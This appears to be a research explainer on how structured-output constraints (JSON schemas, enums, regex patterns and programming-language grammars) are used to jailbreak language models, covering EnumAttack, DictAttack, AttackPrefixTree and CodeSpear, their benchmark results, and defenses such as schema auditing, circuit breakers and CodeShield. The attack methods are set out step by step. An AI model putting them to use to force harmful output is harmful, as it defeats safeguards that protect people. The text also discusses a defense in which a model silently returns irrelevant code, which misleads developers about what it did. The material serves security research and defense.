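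A classifier is the only one of the four designs that still works when the model doesn't refuse. It mainly burdens people who do legitimate work in sensitive areas. A biology company, for example, may have to build retries into its software and accept that a different model sometimes answers. If the software shows or uses output fields as they arrive, it also needs a way to withdraw what it has already passed on.

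The developer's program is simplest when the model can't leave the schema to refuse. Together AI, which hosts models for developers, describes a plain mask that works this way, and a self-hosted server can apply one too. If the schema has a free text field, the model can still apologize there, but the program may store the apology as data. If the schema contains only numbers and enums, the model has to choose a permitted value even when none is appropriate. For example, a moderation tool that can answer only "allow" or "block" will give one of those answers even for a message in a language the model can't read. The program can't distinguish that guess from a considered answer, so the developer has to add a third value such as "unsure" or check the message another way.

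## Harmful text placed in a JSON schema

Robust Intelligence put its required opening in a field's description, which the mask didn't enforce. If a caller puts the same words in an enum, the mask forces the model to write them exactly. *Output Constraints as Attack Surface* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2025) showed that enums can draw harmful answers from models that normally decline the same requests in chat. The team first tested eight models, then extended the work to 13 in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, for the computer security conference ACM CCS 2026. Zhang, Lu and Li, who study grammars for program code, are a different team.

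### Text in the prompt and text in the output rules

The researchers borrow two terms from computer networking. They call the prompt the data plane because it holds the content the model works on, and they call the schema or grammar the control plane because it governs what the server lets the model write. They argue that providers built their filters to check prompts and left the output rules unchecked.

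The researchers first sent GPT-4o the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench directly. For 489 of them, it returned short, nearly identical refusals, which they guessed came from a filter outside the model. Another 25 got longer refusals that apparently came from the model itself, and GPT-4o answered the other 6. They then used EnumAttack, which keeps the prompt harmless and puts the harmful text in the schema. All 520 attempts succeeded, and none triggered the short refusal.

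A harmless schema shows how EnumAttack works. Suppose the schema has two text fields. The field "opinion" is an enum with one item, "Winter is the best season of the year", and the field "reasons" accepts any text. Without the constraint, the model might prefer spring and give the winter sentence a probability of one in a million. The mask allows only tokens that continue the permitted sentence, so that probability rises to 1. By the time the model reaches "reasons", it has already written that winter is the best season, so it will probably defend winter, although the mask would also allow it to write "On reflection, I prefer spring".

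EnumAttack similarly uses fixed text to set up a harmful answer, which the model continues in the free fields. This has much the same effect as prefill, except that the caller's words appear inside a JSON string rather than at the start of the answer.

### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues used five benchmarks: AdvBench, SORRY-Bench (440 requests), StrongREJECT (311), JailbreakBench (100) and HarmBench (100). GPT-4o judged the answers, but at first it refused to judge more than a fifth of them, apparently because the material was so offensive. The refusals stopped when the researchers used constrained decoding to limit its output to "harmful" or "safe" and two ratings from 1 to 5. This forced GPT-4o to give a verdict even when it was unsure. GPT-4o was also one of the tested models, so it graded some of its own answers.

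The two ratings measure how specific and how convincing an answer is. With both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they give the StrongREJECT score:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2, where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

A vague but fairly convincing answer, rated 0.25 for specificity and 0.75 for convincingness, would score 0.5 but count as a full success in the attack success rate. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks.

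| Model | Attack success rate, direct request | Attack success rate, EnumAttack | StrongREJECT score, EnumAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 99.2% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.3% | 98.1% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2% | 90.1% | 82.8% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 22.2% | 97.4% | 73.7% |

On the three hosted models, EnumAttack had an average success rate of 95.8% with a single query per request. These averages weight each benchmark equally, regardless of size. The models' resistance to direct requests varied a lot between benchmarks. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.2% of direct requests from AdvBench but 33.9% of those from SORRY-Bench. The researchers also tested EnumAttack on Mistral Nemo, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using only AdvBench, and it succeeded on 98.7% to 100% of requests.

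Phi-3.5-MoE, an open-weight model from Microsoft, complied about as often as the others but gave less useful answers. The researchers attribute this to deeper safety training. They raised its score from 73.7% to 83.0% by forcing its output to begin with part of an answer from GPT-4o. If the judge read the whole JSON object, some of that gain may come from GPT-4o's text.

The work received the ACM's "Results Reproduced" badge, so the figures don't come only from the researchers' own runs. But the score doesn't measure accuracy, so a convincing and specific answer can score well even if it's wrong.

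### Checking the schema as well as the prompt

EnumAttack puts plainly worded harmful text in the schema, so the obvious defense is to check the schema. When a guard model did this, the attack's success rate fell to 7.9%.

Zhang and colleagues then developed DictAttack, which divides the request between the prompt and the schema. Its success rate was 94.3% to 99.5% on four flagship models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120b. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers received a StrongREJECT score of 0.98, close to the judge's highest rating for specific and convincing answers.

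Zhang and colleagues also tested DictAttack on GPT-4o with a guard that read both parts of the request, and they report a success rate of 75.8%. They appear to have subtracted the guard's detection rate of 24.2% from 100%, which would count every attack the guard missed as a success. If 5% of the missed attacks had failed anyway, the true rate would be 72%. This hardly changes the conclusion, since the guard missed about three in four attacks despite reading both parts. Detecting the attack requires interpreting the parts together, which GPT-4o evidently did better than the guard.

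### Does the mask explain the result?

The researchers describe a two-step attack in which the mask forces harmful text into the answer and the model then completes it. They attribute the model's completion to the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues described.

A model may also read the schema as ordinary text. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to understand complicated schemas, which requires the model to read them, and Anthropic's server describes the required format to Claude in a system prompt. On such services, a harmful request in an enum is also an instruction in an unusual place, like the function descriptions in Wu and colleagues' attack. The model might follow it even if the server didn't enforce the schema. Whether the model sees the grammar depends on the server, although Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it "is not exposed to LLM itself".

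Comparing EnumAttack with a direct request can't settle this, because three things change at once: the harmful text moves from the prompt to the schema, the answer becomes JSON, and the model has to write fixed sentences. We can separate two of these factors by asking whether the model reads the schema and whether the server enforces it.

| | Server enforces the schema | Server doesn't enforce it |
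|---|---|---|
| Model reads the schema | Probably the tests on hosted models | Not tested |
| Model doesn't read the schema | Probably the tests on open-weight models | The model sees only a harmless prompt |

The open-weight results are the best evidence for the researchers' explanation. The researchers ran those models on vLLM, which normally passes a schema to the decoding engine without including it in the model's prompt. If they kept that default, the harmful text entered the context only as each model was forced to write it. The attack still worked almost every time, so it doesn't seem to depend on the schema being in the prompt.

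Enforcement may still have contributed on hosted models. The missing test is to put the same schema in an ordinary message and ask for a matching answer with enforcement off. Similar attacks gave mixed results. Wu and colleagues' function descriptions seldom worked in a chat message, but Robust Intelligence's schema often worked even though it fixed only a few labels. The wording of a schema may therefore have a large effect even where the mask permits a refusal.

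An analysis of Phi-3.5-MoE separates some of the other ingredients. The researchers tracked the five most probable openings of the model's answer as they added parts of the attack:

- With a direct request, nearly all the probability went to refusals, and adding an agreeing phrase made almost no difference.
- Requiring JSON roughly halved the probability of a refusal.
- EnumAttack eliminated direct refusals, but the model was still quite likely to continue with something safe.
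- Adding a harmless system prompt made harmful continuations the most likely.
- With part of GPT-4o's answer forced as well, all five of the likeliest continuations were strongly harmful.

So the JSON format and the system prompt mattered, as well as the forced sentence. The weak effect of an agreeing phrase also fits Struppek and colleagues' results with prefill. This illustration covers only one model, though, and has no version in which Phi reads the schema without a mask.

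The project page overstates the mask's effect when it says the decoding engine "deterministically forces the target model to commit to the malicious trajectory". The mask guarantees that the fixed text appears, but the free fields accept any string, including a refusal. GPT-4o could have refused in those fields on all 520 AdvBench requests and never did. The mask creates a context in which the model seldom refuses, so the model's training is as much at fault as the interface.

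### The circuit-breaker test

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, are meant to make safety training work at every position in an answer. They change the model's hidden states whenever it processes harmful content, instead of teaching it to write a refusal.

Developers train a copy of the model while keeping the original for comparison. Let h be the original's hidden state on a piece of text and h′ the copy's. In simplified form, training minimizes

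a × max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text, and b × ‖h − h′‖ on harmless text, where a and b set the balance between the two goals.

The cosine is 1 if the two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated, so the first term pushes the copy's state on harmful text away from the original's. The second term keeps the copy's behavior on harmless text close to the original's. A model trained this way often starts producing nonsense partway through a harmful answer, and in principle it doesn't matter who wrote the answer's opening.

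Zhang and colleagues tested EnumAttack on Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breakers. The circuit breakers cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 32%, a large improvement for a method that changes only the model's parameters and doesn't check the schema. This result also supports the idea that ordinary safety training is too shallow. But when the researchers combined EnumAttack with an attack on the prompt, the combined attack succeeded 78% of the time despite the circuit breakers.

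One possible reason is that circuit breakers react to hidden states resembling those in their training examples, and a disguised prompt may produce different ones. The project page concludes that "internal safety alignment alone cannot stop it". That seems right for the combined attack on this small model from 2024, but when EnumAttack was used alone, the training stopped most of the attacks that had worked before.

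### Excluding refusals with a pattern

AttackPrefixTree, an earlier method, uses the output rules to forbid the phrases with which the model would refuse, rather than to fix what it must write, as EnumAttack does. Li, Xiong and colleagues described AttackPrefixTree in *Exploiting Prefix-Tree in Structured Output Interfaces for Enhancing Jailbreak Attacking* in February 2025.

The attack adds refusal openings to a list of excluded phrases as they appear, and a guard model selects which continuations to pursue. Unlike logit bias, a pattern can exclude a phrase at just one point in the answer. The method relies on models using a fairly small set of phrases to refuse. Long lists are slow to process, and the server could time out with more than 30 excluded openings.

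Li and colleagues tested their attack on Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen chat models from 2023. Its success rate averaged 98% on AdvBench, 96% on JailbreakBench and 72% on HarmBench, two or three percentage points higher than an earlier attack that suppresses refusals through the logits. They call the gain limited and say their main contribution is identifying structured output as a route for attack.

On two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the attack always succeeded when applied to the reasoning, but only 35% to 44% of the time when applied to the final answer after the model had reasoned. Struppek and colleagues later saw a similar gap with prefill.

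It is disputed whether common engines can run the attack. The paper's example pattern uses negative lookahead, regular-expression notation for text that must not come next. Li and colleagues report running the attack on vLLM with Outlines, but vLLM screens patterns before passing them to Outlines. The code documented in vLLM's *backend_outlines* checks for features missing from regex-automata, the library that processes the patterns, and that library has no general support for lookahead. XGrammar's documentation page *Lark Grammar* also doesn't list lookahead among the regular-expression notation that engine supports.

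The experiment may still have been possible, because support changes from version to version and an engine can exclude phrases without lookahead. An older guide, Outlines' *Custom FSM Operations*, shows how to build one finite-state machine for the permitted strings and another for strings containing "pink" or "elephant", then subtract the second from the first. The same method can remove any finite list of refusal openings. However, the user needs an engine that accepts such a machine, and a hosted API that takes only schemas or a limited pattern notation may not accept one. Li and colleagues describe an attacker with only API access, but they ran every test on their own servers.

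### Who supplies the schema

In most of these tests the attacker is the caller, who writes the schema to get a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues also consider callers who don't write their own schemas. An AI agent may load tool definitions from an outside server through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Each definition includes a schema, so a malicious tool or a compromised part of the agent's software could supply fixed text that the user never sees and that a developer checking only users' messages would miss.

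The researchers told OpenAI and Google about the weakness in early 2025 and waited an agreed period before publishing details. They also notified the maintainers of XGrammar, who acknowledged the issue. They can't see what OpenAI and Google have changed on their servers, and they warn readers not to assume that any particular service is fixed. The public code contains only a cleaned-up demonstration, and other researchers must verify their affiliation to get the full test software.

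An engine's maintainers can provide only part of the defense against harmful text in a schema. XGrammar takes a grammar and a list of logits and excludes the tokens the grammar doesn't allow. Deciding whether an enum contains a harmful request requires a guard model, which the company running the server would have to add.

### The proposed remedies

Schema auditing is the easiest remedy to add. Servers already compile and cache each new schema, so a provider could have a guard model check it at the same time and reuse the result. A guard that looks only for dangerous words would also flag legitimate schemas, such as a moderation tool's schema whose enum lists "weapons" and "self-harm" as categories. Checking only the schema isn't a reliable defense against DictAttack, because defending against it would require a new check for every combination of schema and prompt.

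Zhang and colleagues also propose that the server always allow refusal tokens, such as those for "I'm sorry", whatever the grammar or schema requires. This would work against EnumAttack only if the model could still refuse while writing the fixed text. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that its refusal field allows this.

Suppose the model can refuse partway through a harmful fixed text of 20 tokens, and at each token it prefers refusing 10% of the time. It would then finish the text only 0.9²⁰ of the time, or about 12%. But if it also refused at one in a thousand tokens of harmless fixed text, about 2% of 20-token fields would break off, and developers adopted schemas to avoid such failures. The researchers acknowledge this conflict. Allowing refusals this way would add little in free text fields, where the model could already apologize.

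A variation is to train the model to produce special marker tokens when it recognizes a sensitive subject. The grammar would always allow these markers, and the server could alert a filter or stop the answer when one appears. The server could also remove the marker before returning the answer, so that, unlike an apology, it wouldn't end up in the JSON. But the model would need new training, and it would have to recognize the danger after being forced into a harmful context.

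The last proposal is to record which tokens the caller forced. The researchers' own judging form, which places a harmful question and answer next to a verdict, shows most clearly why this would help. The form is ordinary safety research if the caller supplied the question and answer for grading, but a jailbreak if the model wrote the harmful answer itself. The JSON is the same in both cases, so a filter that checks only the finished text must either block the research or let the attack through. The decoding engine can identify the text that the schema dictated and could pass that information to the filter with little overhead.

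This would help only if the provider checks outputs. In early 2025, the researchers saw no sign that the OpenAI and Gemini APIs did, and suggested that cost and delay were the reasons. Anthropic's streaming classifiers do check outputs, but Anthropic hasn't said whether they distinguish forced text from the model's own.

### Claude and the models of 2026

Zhang and colleagues did not test Claude because Anthropic's API had no schema enforcement at the time. Anthropic has since added it, but nobody appears to have published a test of EnumAttack or DictAttack on a Claude model.

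Such a test would be useful because Anthropic now recommends schemas as one replacement for prefill, as Kien Do, a software developer at TrendAI Research, notes. A one-item enum restores part of the control callers lost when Anthropic removed prefill, since it apparently lets them fix whole sentences inside Claude's answer, though not its first words.

Claude also has protections that the tested open-weight models lacked, including the streaming classifiers and the chance to reason before the JSON begins. The system prompt that describes the format may also help, because if it includes the enum's text, Claude can read a harmful request before the mask forces it to write anything. A plain vLLM server doesn't show the model that text beforehand. Reading the schema might therefore make Claude safer, even if it makes another model easier to instruct.

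Evidence on other providers' current models is equally limited. The four flagship models in the DictAttack tests all date from 2025, and there appear to be no published results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. However, DictAttack's success on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that the weakness persisted for at least one model generation after the researchers warned OpenAI and Google.

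## Programming-language grammars that leave no room for refusal

EnumAttack requires the caller to write harmful text in the schema, where a guard model that reads the schema could detect it. Zhang, Lu and Li showed in June 2026 that an attack can work without harmful text in the schema. Their attack, CodeSpear, sends a harmful coding request with a standard grammar for a programming language such as Python, which a developer might download to prevent syntax errors in generated code. The grammar contains nothing harmful, but it does not allow a sentence like "I cannot assist with that".

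Honest customers use such grammars too, so a provider can't stop the attack by looking for suspicious grammars. Fireworks AI's *What is grammar-based structured output?* describes a setting that forces any model the company hosts to follow a grammar the caller supplies. The company's *Why do all LLMs need structured output modes* suggests, among other uses, a grammar that accepts only valid C. With that grammar, a small Mistral model wrote an "ugly but correct C program".

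### Why more training on refusals doesn't help

Let L(G) be the set of all strings that a grammar G accepts, and R the set of refusals a model might write. The mask gives zero probability to every string outside L(G), so the probability of a refusal in answer to a request x is

Q(refusal | x) = Σ Q(w | x), where the sum runs over every string w that is in both R and L(G).

If the two sets have no string in common, the sum is zero. Training can raise the model's own probability of refusing from 97% to 99.99%, but it does not change L(G), so the probability of refusing under the grammar stays at zero.

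A JSON schema with a free-text field leaves room for refusal, because `{"answer": "I cannot assist with that"}` satisfies the schema. A Python grammar blocks the same sentence at its second word. "I" is a valid variable name, so the mask allows it, but no valid program can follow it with "cannot".

Python doesn't quite meet the condition either, since a program can contain ordinary prose in several places. According to the *Lexical analysis* chapter of Python's reference text, the syntax ignores comments, which run from a hash character to the end of the line. A model could put its refusal in a comment if the grammar accepts them. It could also put the refusal in a string, since `print("I can't help with that")` is a complete Python program. A few English sentences are themselves valid Python, such as "Help is not available", which parses as a comparison between two variables.

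An attacker can leave comments out of the grammar and lose almost nothing, because a program runs the same without them. Strings are harder to leave out, since most useful programs need them for file names, messages and the like. So a model that must write Python can usually still refuse inside a string, although it didn't learn to refuse that way in training. Whether it does so depends on how far its safety training carries over from prose to code.

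Earlier evidence suggested that safety training doesn't carry over well to code. *CodeAttack* (2024) presented harmful requests as code completion and concluded that safety training needs to generalize better to unfamiliar domains. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen sets of malicious-code requests and mentioned their own unpublished tests on thirteen coding models. The models refused nearly all requests to explain something harmful, but complied more often when matching requests asked for the program itself. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. These tests did not constrain output with a grammar.

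### Ten models and 502 requests

Zhang and colleagues used 182 requests from RMCBench and 320 from MalwareBench, both of which are in Young and Moody's review. They left out the versions that already contain a jailbreak, so that any change would come from the grammar. They ran five open-weight models on their own machines and five others through commercial APIs. OpenAI served GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and Fireworks AI served MiniMax-M2.5, MiniMax-M2.7 and GPT-OSS-120B.

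Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged every answer. The attack success rate counts answers with harmful content, including code that does only part of what the request asked for. The stricter malicious rate counts only answers whose code appears to carry out the request. The researchers ran each test three times and averaged the results. The table averages the results for the two sets of requests, giving each set equal weight.

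| Model | Harmful answers, no grammar | Harmful answers, code grammar | Code that carries out the request, no grammar | Code that carries out the request, code grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.0% | 52.8% | 15.0% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.3% | 52.8% | 14.4% | 30.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.9% | 65.5% | 7.5% | 26.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 19.6% | 82.5% | 8.2% | 45.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 83.4% | 10.1% | 49.6% |
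| **Average, API models** | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.4% | 83.1% | 22.0% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 61.0% | 92.2% | 42.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.9% | 84.3% | 43.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58.9% | 82.8% | 39.7% | 61.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 54.5% | 66.7% | 35.2% | 32.9% |
| **Average, local models** | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |

The API models give the clearest evidence of the grammar's effect because they refused most of the plain requests. The main finding for the local models is that most were not very safe with coding requests even without an attack. Four of the five gave harmful answers to more than half of the plain requests. Qwen2.5-7B did so for 72%, so the grammar could raise its rate by at most 28 percentage points.

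The attack's results were weakest on LLaMA3-8B. On RMCBench, the grammar raised the model's share of harmful answers only from 60.3% to 63.4%. On MalwareBench that share rose from 48.7% to 70.1%, but the share of programs that did what the request asked fell from 34.0% to 27.0%. That drop may be an effect of the distortion described in the first section, in which a mask pushes a model into answers it would not otherwise have given.

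The choice of measure matters most for GPT-5 on MalwareBench. Without a grammar, the judge found something harmful in 31.9% of GPT-5's answers, but only 4.1% contained code that carried out the request. With the grammar, these figures rose to 50.1% and 19.1%. GPT-5 therefore wrote apparently functional malicious code for about 61 of the 320 requests, up from 13. This is a much larger relative increase than the rise in attack success rate, although four in five requests still failed by the stricter measure.

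### How much the grammar explains

CodeSpear isolates the mask's effect better than EnumAttack did, because the request stays in the prompt and the grammar contains no instruction that a model could follow. The result also isn't limited to Python, since more than 70% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's answers were still harmful under C++ and Java grammars.

OpenAI's API applies free grammars to the input of a custom tool, so the researchers presumably had to force GPT-5 to call such a tool as well as supply a grammar. Fireworks AI applies the grammar to the response itself. This difference might explain part of the gap between GPT-5 and the MiniMax models, but the models differ in many other ways.

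The researchers compared CodeSpear with seven alternatives, including the plain request, a well-known role-playing prompt and a translation of each request into Swahili. On the API models, role-playing reduced the share of harmful answers from 22.0% for the plain request to 13.8%. The best alternative, CodeJailbreaker, which disguises a request as a message describing a change to a code base, reached 40.0%. AttackPrefixTree, which bans refusal phrases, reached 27.7%. On the local models it did worse than the plain request, although it had done far better in its inventors' tests. Many jailbreaks make a model's answers less competent, and malicious code was counted as harmful only if it was competent.

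CodeSpear didn't do best in every comparison. CodeJailbreaker did better on GPT-OSS-120B with the RMCBench requests. On GPT-5 with MalwareBench, the benchmark's own jailbreak templates produced code that carried out the request more often than CodeSpear did (24.2% against 19.1%).

The figures come from an AI judge. The researchers graded 100 randomly chosen answers themselves and agreed with the judge 87% of the time on whether the content was harmful and 85% of the time on whether the code carried out the request. Errors of that size could account for LLaMA3-8B's rise of three percentage points, but not for a rise of 45. Young and Moody say that validation is weak throughout this field. None of the thirteen sets they reviewed came with a standard statistic for how well several judges agree on what counts as a refusal.

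Code that looks functional may also fail when somebody runs it. JAWS-Bench, another of the reviewed sets, gave the same 182 RMCBench requests to AI coding agents and tested the code they produced. On average, the agents accepted 61% of the requests, but only 27% led to code that ran from start to finish. JAWS-Bench tested different models in a different setting, and Young and Moody warn against comparing rates across studies. Still, the gap between accepted requests and working code is a reason to treat the stricter of CodeSpear's two measures as an upper estimate of working malware.

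### GPT-5's empty programs

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini resisted the standard Python grammar better than the other API models. Zhang and colleagues read the answers and found that both models often responded with `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. Python documentation's *The pass statement* describes it as a placeholder for places where the syntax requires a statement but there is nothing to execute yet. For example, `def greet(name): pass` is a valid function that does nothing when called.

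Neither model could decline in a sentence, but both often refused in code by writing a valid, harmless program, such as an empty one. The paper doesn't say whether OpenAI trained them to do this. They could also have learned it from ordinary code, where programmers often write `pass` to mark unfinished work.

The researchers then used a slightly narrower Python grammar that left out this statement. GPT-5's share of harmful answers on RMCBench rose from 55.5% to 70.3%, and GPT-5-mini's from 53.5% to 63.8%. The share of code that carried out the request rose less, from 44.0% to 53.7% for GPT-5 on RMCBench and from 19.1% to 22.5% on MalwareBench.

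Python has other ways to do nothing. *Unravelling the `pass` statement*, a post on Python's syntax, notes that a line containing only the number 42 has the same effect as `pass`. If GPT-5 had learned the general idea of writing something harmless, it could have switched to one of these. The increase in harmful answers suggests that much of its safe behavior depended on `pass` itself, though GPT-5 still gave no harmful answer to about 30% of the RMCBench requests under the narrower grammar.

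### CodeShield: ranking the answers that remain

Zhang and colleagues also developed a defense, CodeShield, that trains a model to fall back on many different harmless programs. They call these programs honeypot code, after the decoys that security teams set up for intruders. The trained model might answer a request for malware with a function that sorts a list. Meta's CodeShield, described in *Shield against LLM generated insecure code*, is an unrelated filter against insecure code.

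Ordinary refusal training leaves a gap, shown here with an invented example that ignores the distortion masking adds. Suppose a model can answer a malicious request in three ways.

| Answer | Before training | After ordinary refusal training | After CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in words | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Harmful code | 8% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| Harmless code | 2% | 0.2% | 0.95% |
| Harmful share when only code is valid | 80% | 80% | 5% |

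In the second column, refusal training has made harmful answers ten times rarer in chat. But it has reduced both kinds of code by the same factor, so their ratio is still four to one, which determines which kind the model is likely to write when a grammar allows only code. CodeShield tries to reverse that ratio.

The training data starts with 744 malicious coding requests from PKU-RLHF, a public safety dataset. DeepSeek-V4-Pro expanded these to 2,000 and wrote a refusal for each. The researchers then ran the model they wanted to protect under a code grammar to collect a harmful program for each request. They also drew five harmless programs per request at random from a large, broad collection of ordinary code, so these programs are unrelated to the request and vary a lot in structure.

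Each harmless program goes into two training pairs:

- The refusal is better than the harmless program.
- The harmless program is better than the harmful one.

That makes 20,000 pairs. The researchers train on them with direct preference optimization, which minimizes the average of

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( P(better | x) / P₀(better | x) ) − log( P(worse | x) / P₀(worse | x) ) ] ).

Here P is the model in training, P₀ is a fixed copy from before training, β sets the strength, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, P and P₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Suppose training makes the better answer twice as likely as before and the worse answer half as likely. The bracket becomes log 4, about 1.39, and with a β of 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss keeps falling as the better answer becomes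 more likely relative to the worse one.

The model learns a single ranking from the training pairs, with refusals first, harmless code second and harmful code last. None of the pairs refers to a grammar, and the model doesn't need to detect one. In chat, the model refuses because that option is available. When a code grammar masks out refusals, the model writes harmless code, which ranks second.

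Zhang and colleagues compared CodeShield with ordinary refusal training, which used the same requests but only ranked refusals above harmful code. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over the two sets of requests.

| Model and request | No extra training | Ordinary refusal training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, no grammar | 28.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, code grammar | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
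| Qwen2.5-7B, no grammar | 71.9% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code grammar | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B, no grammar | 54.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B, code grammar | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B behaves almost exactly like the invented example. Refusal training made it much safer in chat but hardly changed its answers under the grammar. The other two models fit the example less closely. On Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the same training nearly halved the attack's success. This can happen because the harmful program is the worse answer in every training pair, so training can make it less likely relative to other code as well as to refusals. Ordinary refusal training doesn't reliably have this effect, though.

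Oddly, after CodeShield, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of plain requests but only 5.6% of those with a code grammar. One possible reason is that the training had less effect on harmful answers that begin in prose. A chat model usually introduces its code with a sentence such as "Here is a script", but the harmful examples in training were generated under a code grammar and had no such introduction.

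### An attacker who adapts

A narrower grammar had removed GPT-5's empty programs, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether the same approach would defeat CodeShield. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read each harmless answer and revise the grammar to exclude it, for up to ten rounds. The share of harmful answers changed little. The largest increase was on Qwen2.5-7B, where it rose from 3.3% to 8.6% on MalwareBench and from 7.9% to 12.6% on RMCBench. The share fell in two of the six tests.

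The defense works because harmless and harmful programs use the same parts. An attacker can ban `pass` and still get working malware, but a grammar that excludes every program for sorting lists or adding up prices would also have to exclude loops, functions or arithmetic, which malware needs too. Training on more harmless programs per request made the defense stronger, while the models' ability to write ordinary code stayed about the same.

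The test was less demanding than a real attack because the researchers counted only the answer from the final round, while an attacker would keep a harmful answer from any round. If each of ten rounds independently had a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 65% of the time. The rounds are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but the published rates don't rule out a serious weakness against repeated attempts.

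The simulated attacker also changed only the grammar, not the request. In the EnumAttack study, circuit breakers looked strong against the attack alone but not when it was combined with an attack on the prompt. CodeShield might have a similar weakness, since nothing would steer a model toward harmless code if it didn't recognize a disguised request as malicious.

Fine-tuning is a further threat because it can undo any kind of safety training. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning on general subjects can also weaken a model's refusals of malicious-code requests. It proposes SAFEHOLD, a defense for providers that fine-tune models on customers' data. SAFEHOLD keeps the model's first response to trusted test requests close to the original. It also trains the model to complete its refusals, because a model can begin a refusal and then drift away from it. A code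 grammar would still exclude the complete sentences that SAFEHOLD protects, and CodeShield has no special protection against later fine-tuning.

### What CodeShield costs

To preserve the models' programming ability, the researchers added 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to the training. They then tested the models on two standard sets of short programming problems. The table shows the average share of problems that a model solved on its first attempt.

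| Model | No extra training | Ordinary refusal training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 44.9% | 51.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 53.7% | 45.2% | 46.9% |

The researchers call the loss in performance acceptable, which is fair for the Qwen models, one of which improved. But LLaMA3-8B's score fell by nearly seven percentage points, about an eighth of the problems it could solve before. Ordinary refusal training lowered each model's score more than CodeShield did, so the harmless programs don't seem to be the cause of the loss.

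These problems don't resemble harmless requests that a model might mistake for malicious ones, such as a security team's request for a program that scans its own network or imitates an attack on a test machine. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 introduced the false refusal rate, which Young and Moody describe as the share of harmless security requests that a model declines because they look malicious. Zhang and colleagues don't report this rate for CodeShield.

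This kind of mistake is worse for the user than an ordinary false refusal. If a model declines in words, the developer knows what happened and can rephrase the request. A model with CodeShield may instead return a correct program for calculating shipping costs, with no explanation. The code has no syntax errors, so it would pass a format check. A person who reads the code will probably notice, but an automated system might save it, run it or spend money on retries. The developer also can't tell whether the model declined, misunderstood the request or failed.

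Over time, this could make people trust a model less even on harmless tasks. A developer who knows that a model sometimes substitutes irrelevant code on purpose has to consider that possibility every time the code is wrong. The training limits the problem, because the model still prefers to refuse in words whenever the caller allows it.

A model could make its refusal visible by writing a standard phrase, such as "request declined", in a comment or a string for the developer's software to find. But an attacker can usually exclude from the grammar anything a program can easily recognize, just as the researchers excluded `pass`. CodeShield's refusals are harder to exclude because they have no fixed form, but for the same reason an honest developer can't detect them.

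Providers can avoid this conflict on their own servers by letting the model leave the grammar to refuse, as OpenAI does for JSON schemas with its separate refusal field. They could also run a classifier on the finished code. Neither measure helps when attackers run an open-weight model themselves, but such attackers could also undo CodeShield by editing the model's parameters. CodeShield is therefore most useful for companies that host open-weight models and apply customers' grammars strictly, because their customers control the grammar but not the model.

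Zhang and colleagues released CodeShield's code publicly but offer the attack code only to researchers. Unlike the EnumAttack team, they don't mention notifying the providers whose models they tested. In November 2026, OpenAI's guide still showed callers how to attach their own grammar to a custom tool, with GPT-6 Astra in its examples. Nobody appears to have published a test of CodeSpear on that model, so it isn't known whether the model still declines by writing empty programs or has learned a more varied way to decline in code.

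## Safety rules enforced during decoding: secure code and robot actions

Developers and operators can also use masks to prevent harm. A company can require generated code to check its input, and a robot's operator can rule out every movement that leads into a stairwell. A mask can guarantee that the output follows a rule only if software can check that rule while the output is still incomplete.

### What a constraint can guarantee

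Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) explain the guarantee in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*. A mask accepts a token only if the text can still end as a valid output, as described in the first section. If the decoder also lets the model stop only when the output is complete and valid, every finished output obeys the rule.

The decoder needs a checker that can tell whether an unfinished program still has a valid ending. An ordinary compiler can't do this, because it rejects half a program even if the next line would make it valid. For some rules, such a checker is hard to build. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* that a program that hasn't yet validated its input may still do so later. The decoder therefore can't reject it for that reason alone.

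As with JSON schemas, the guarantee doesn't cover outputs that hit the length limit before they are finished.

### Requiring a bounds check

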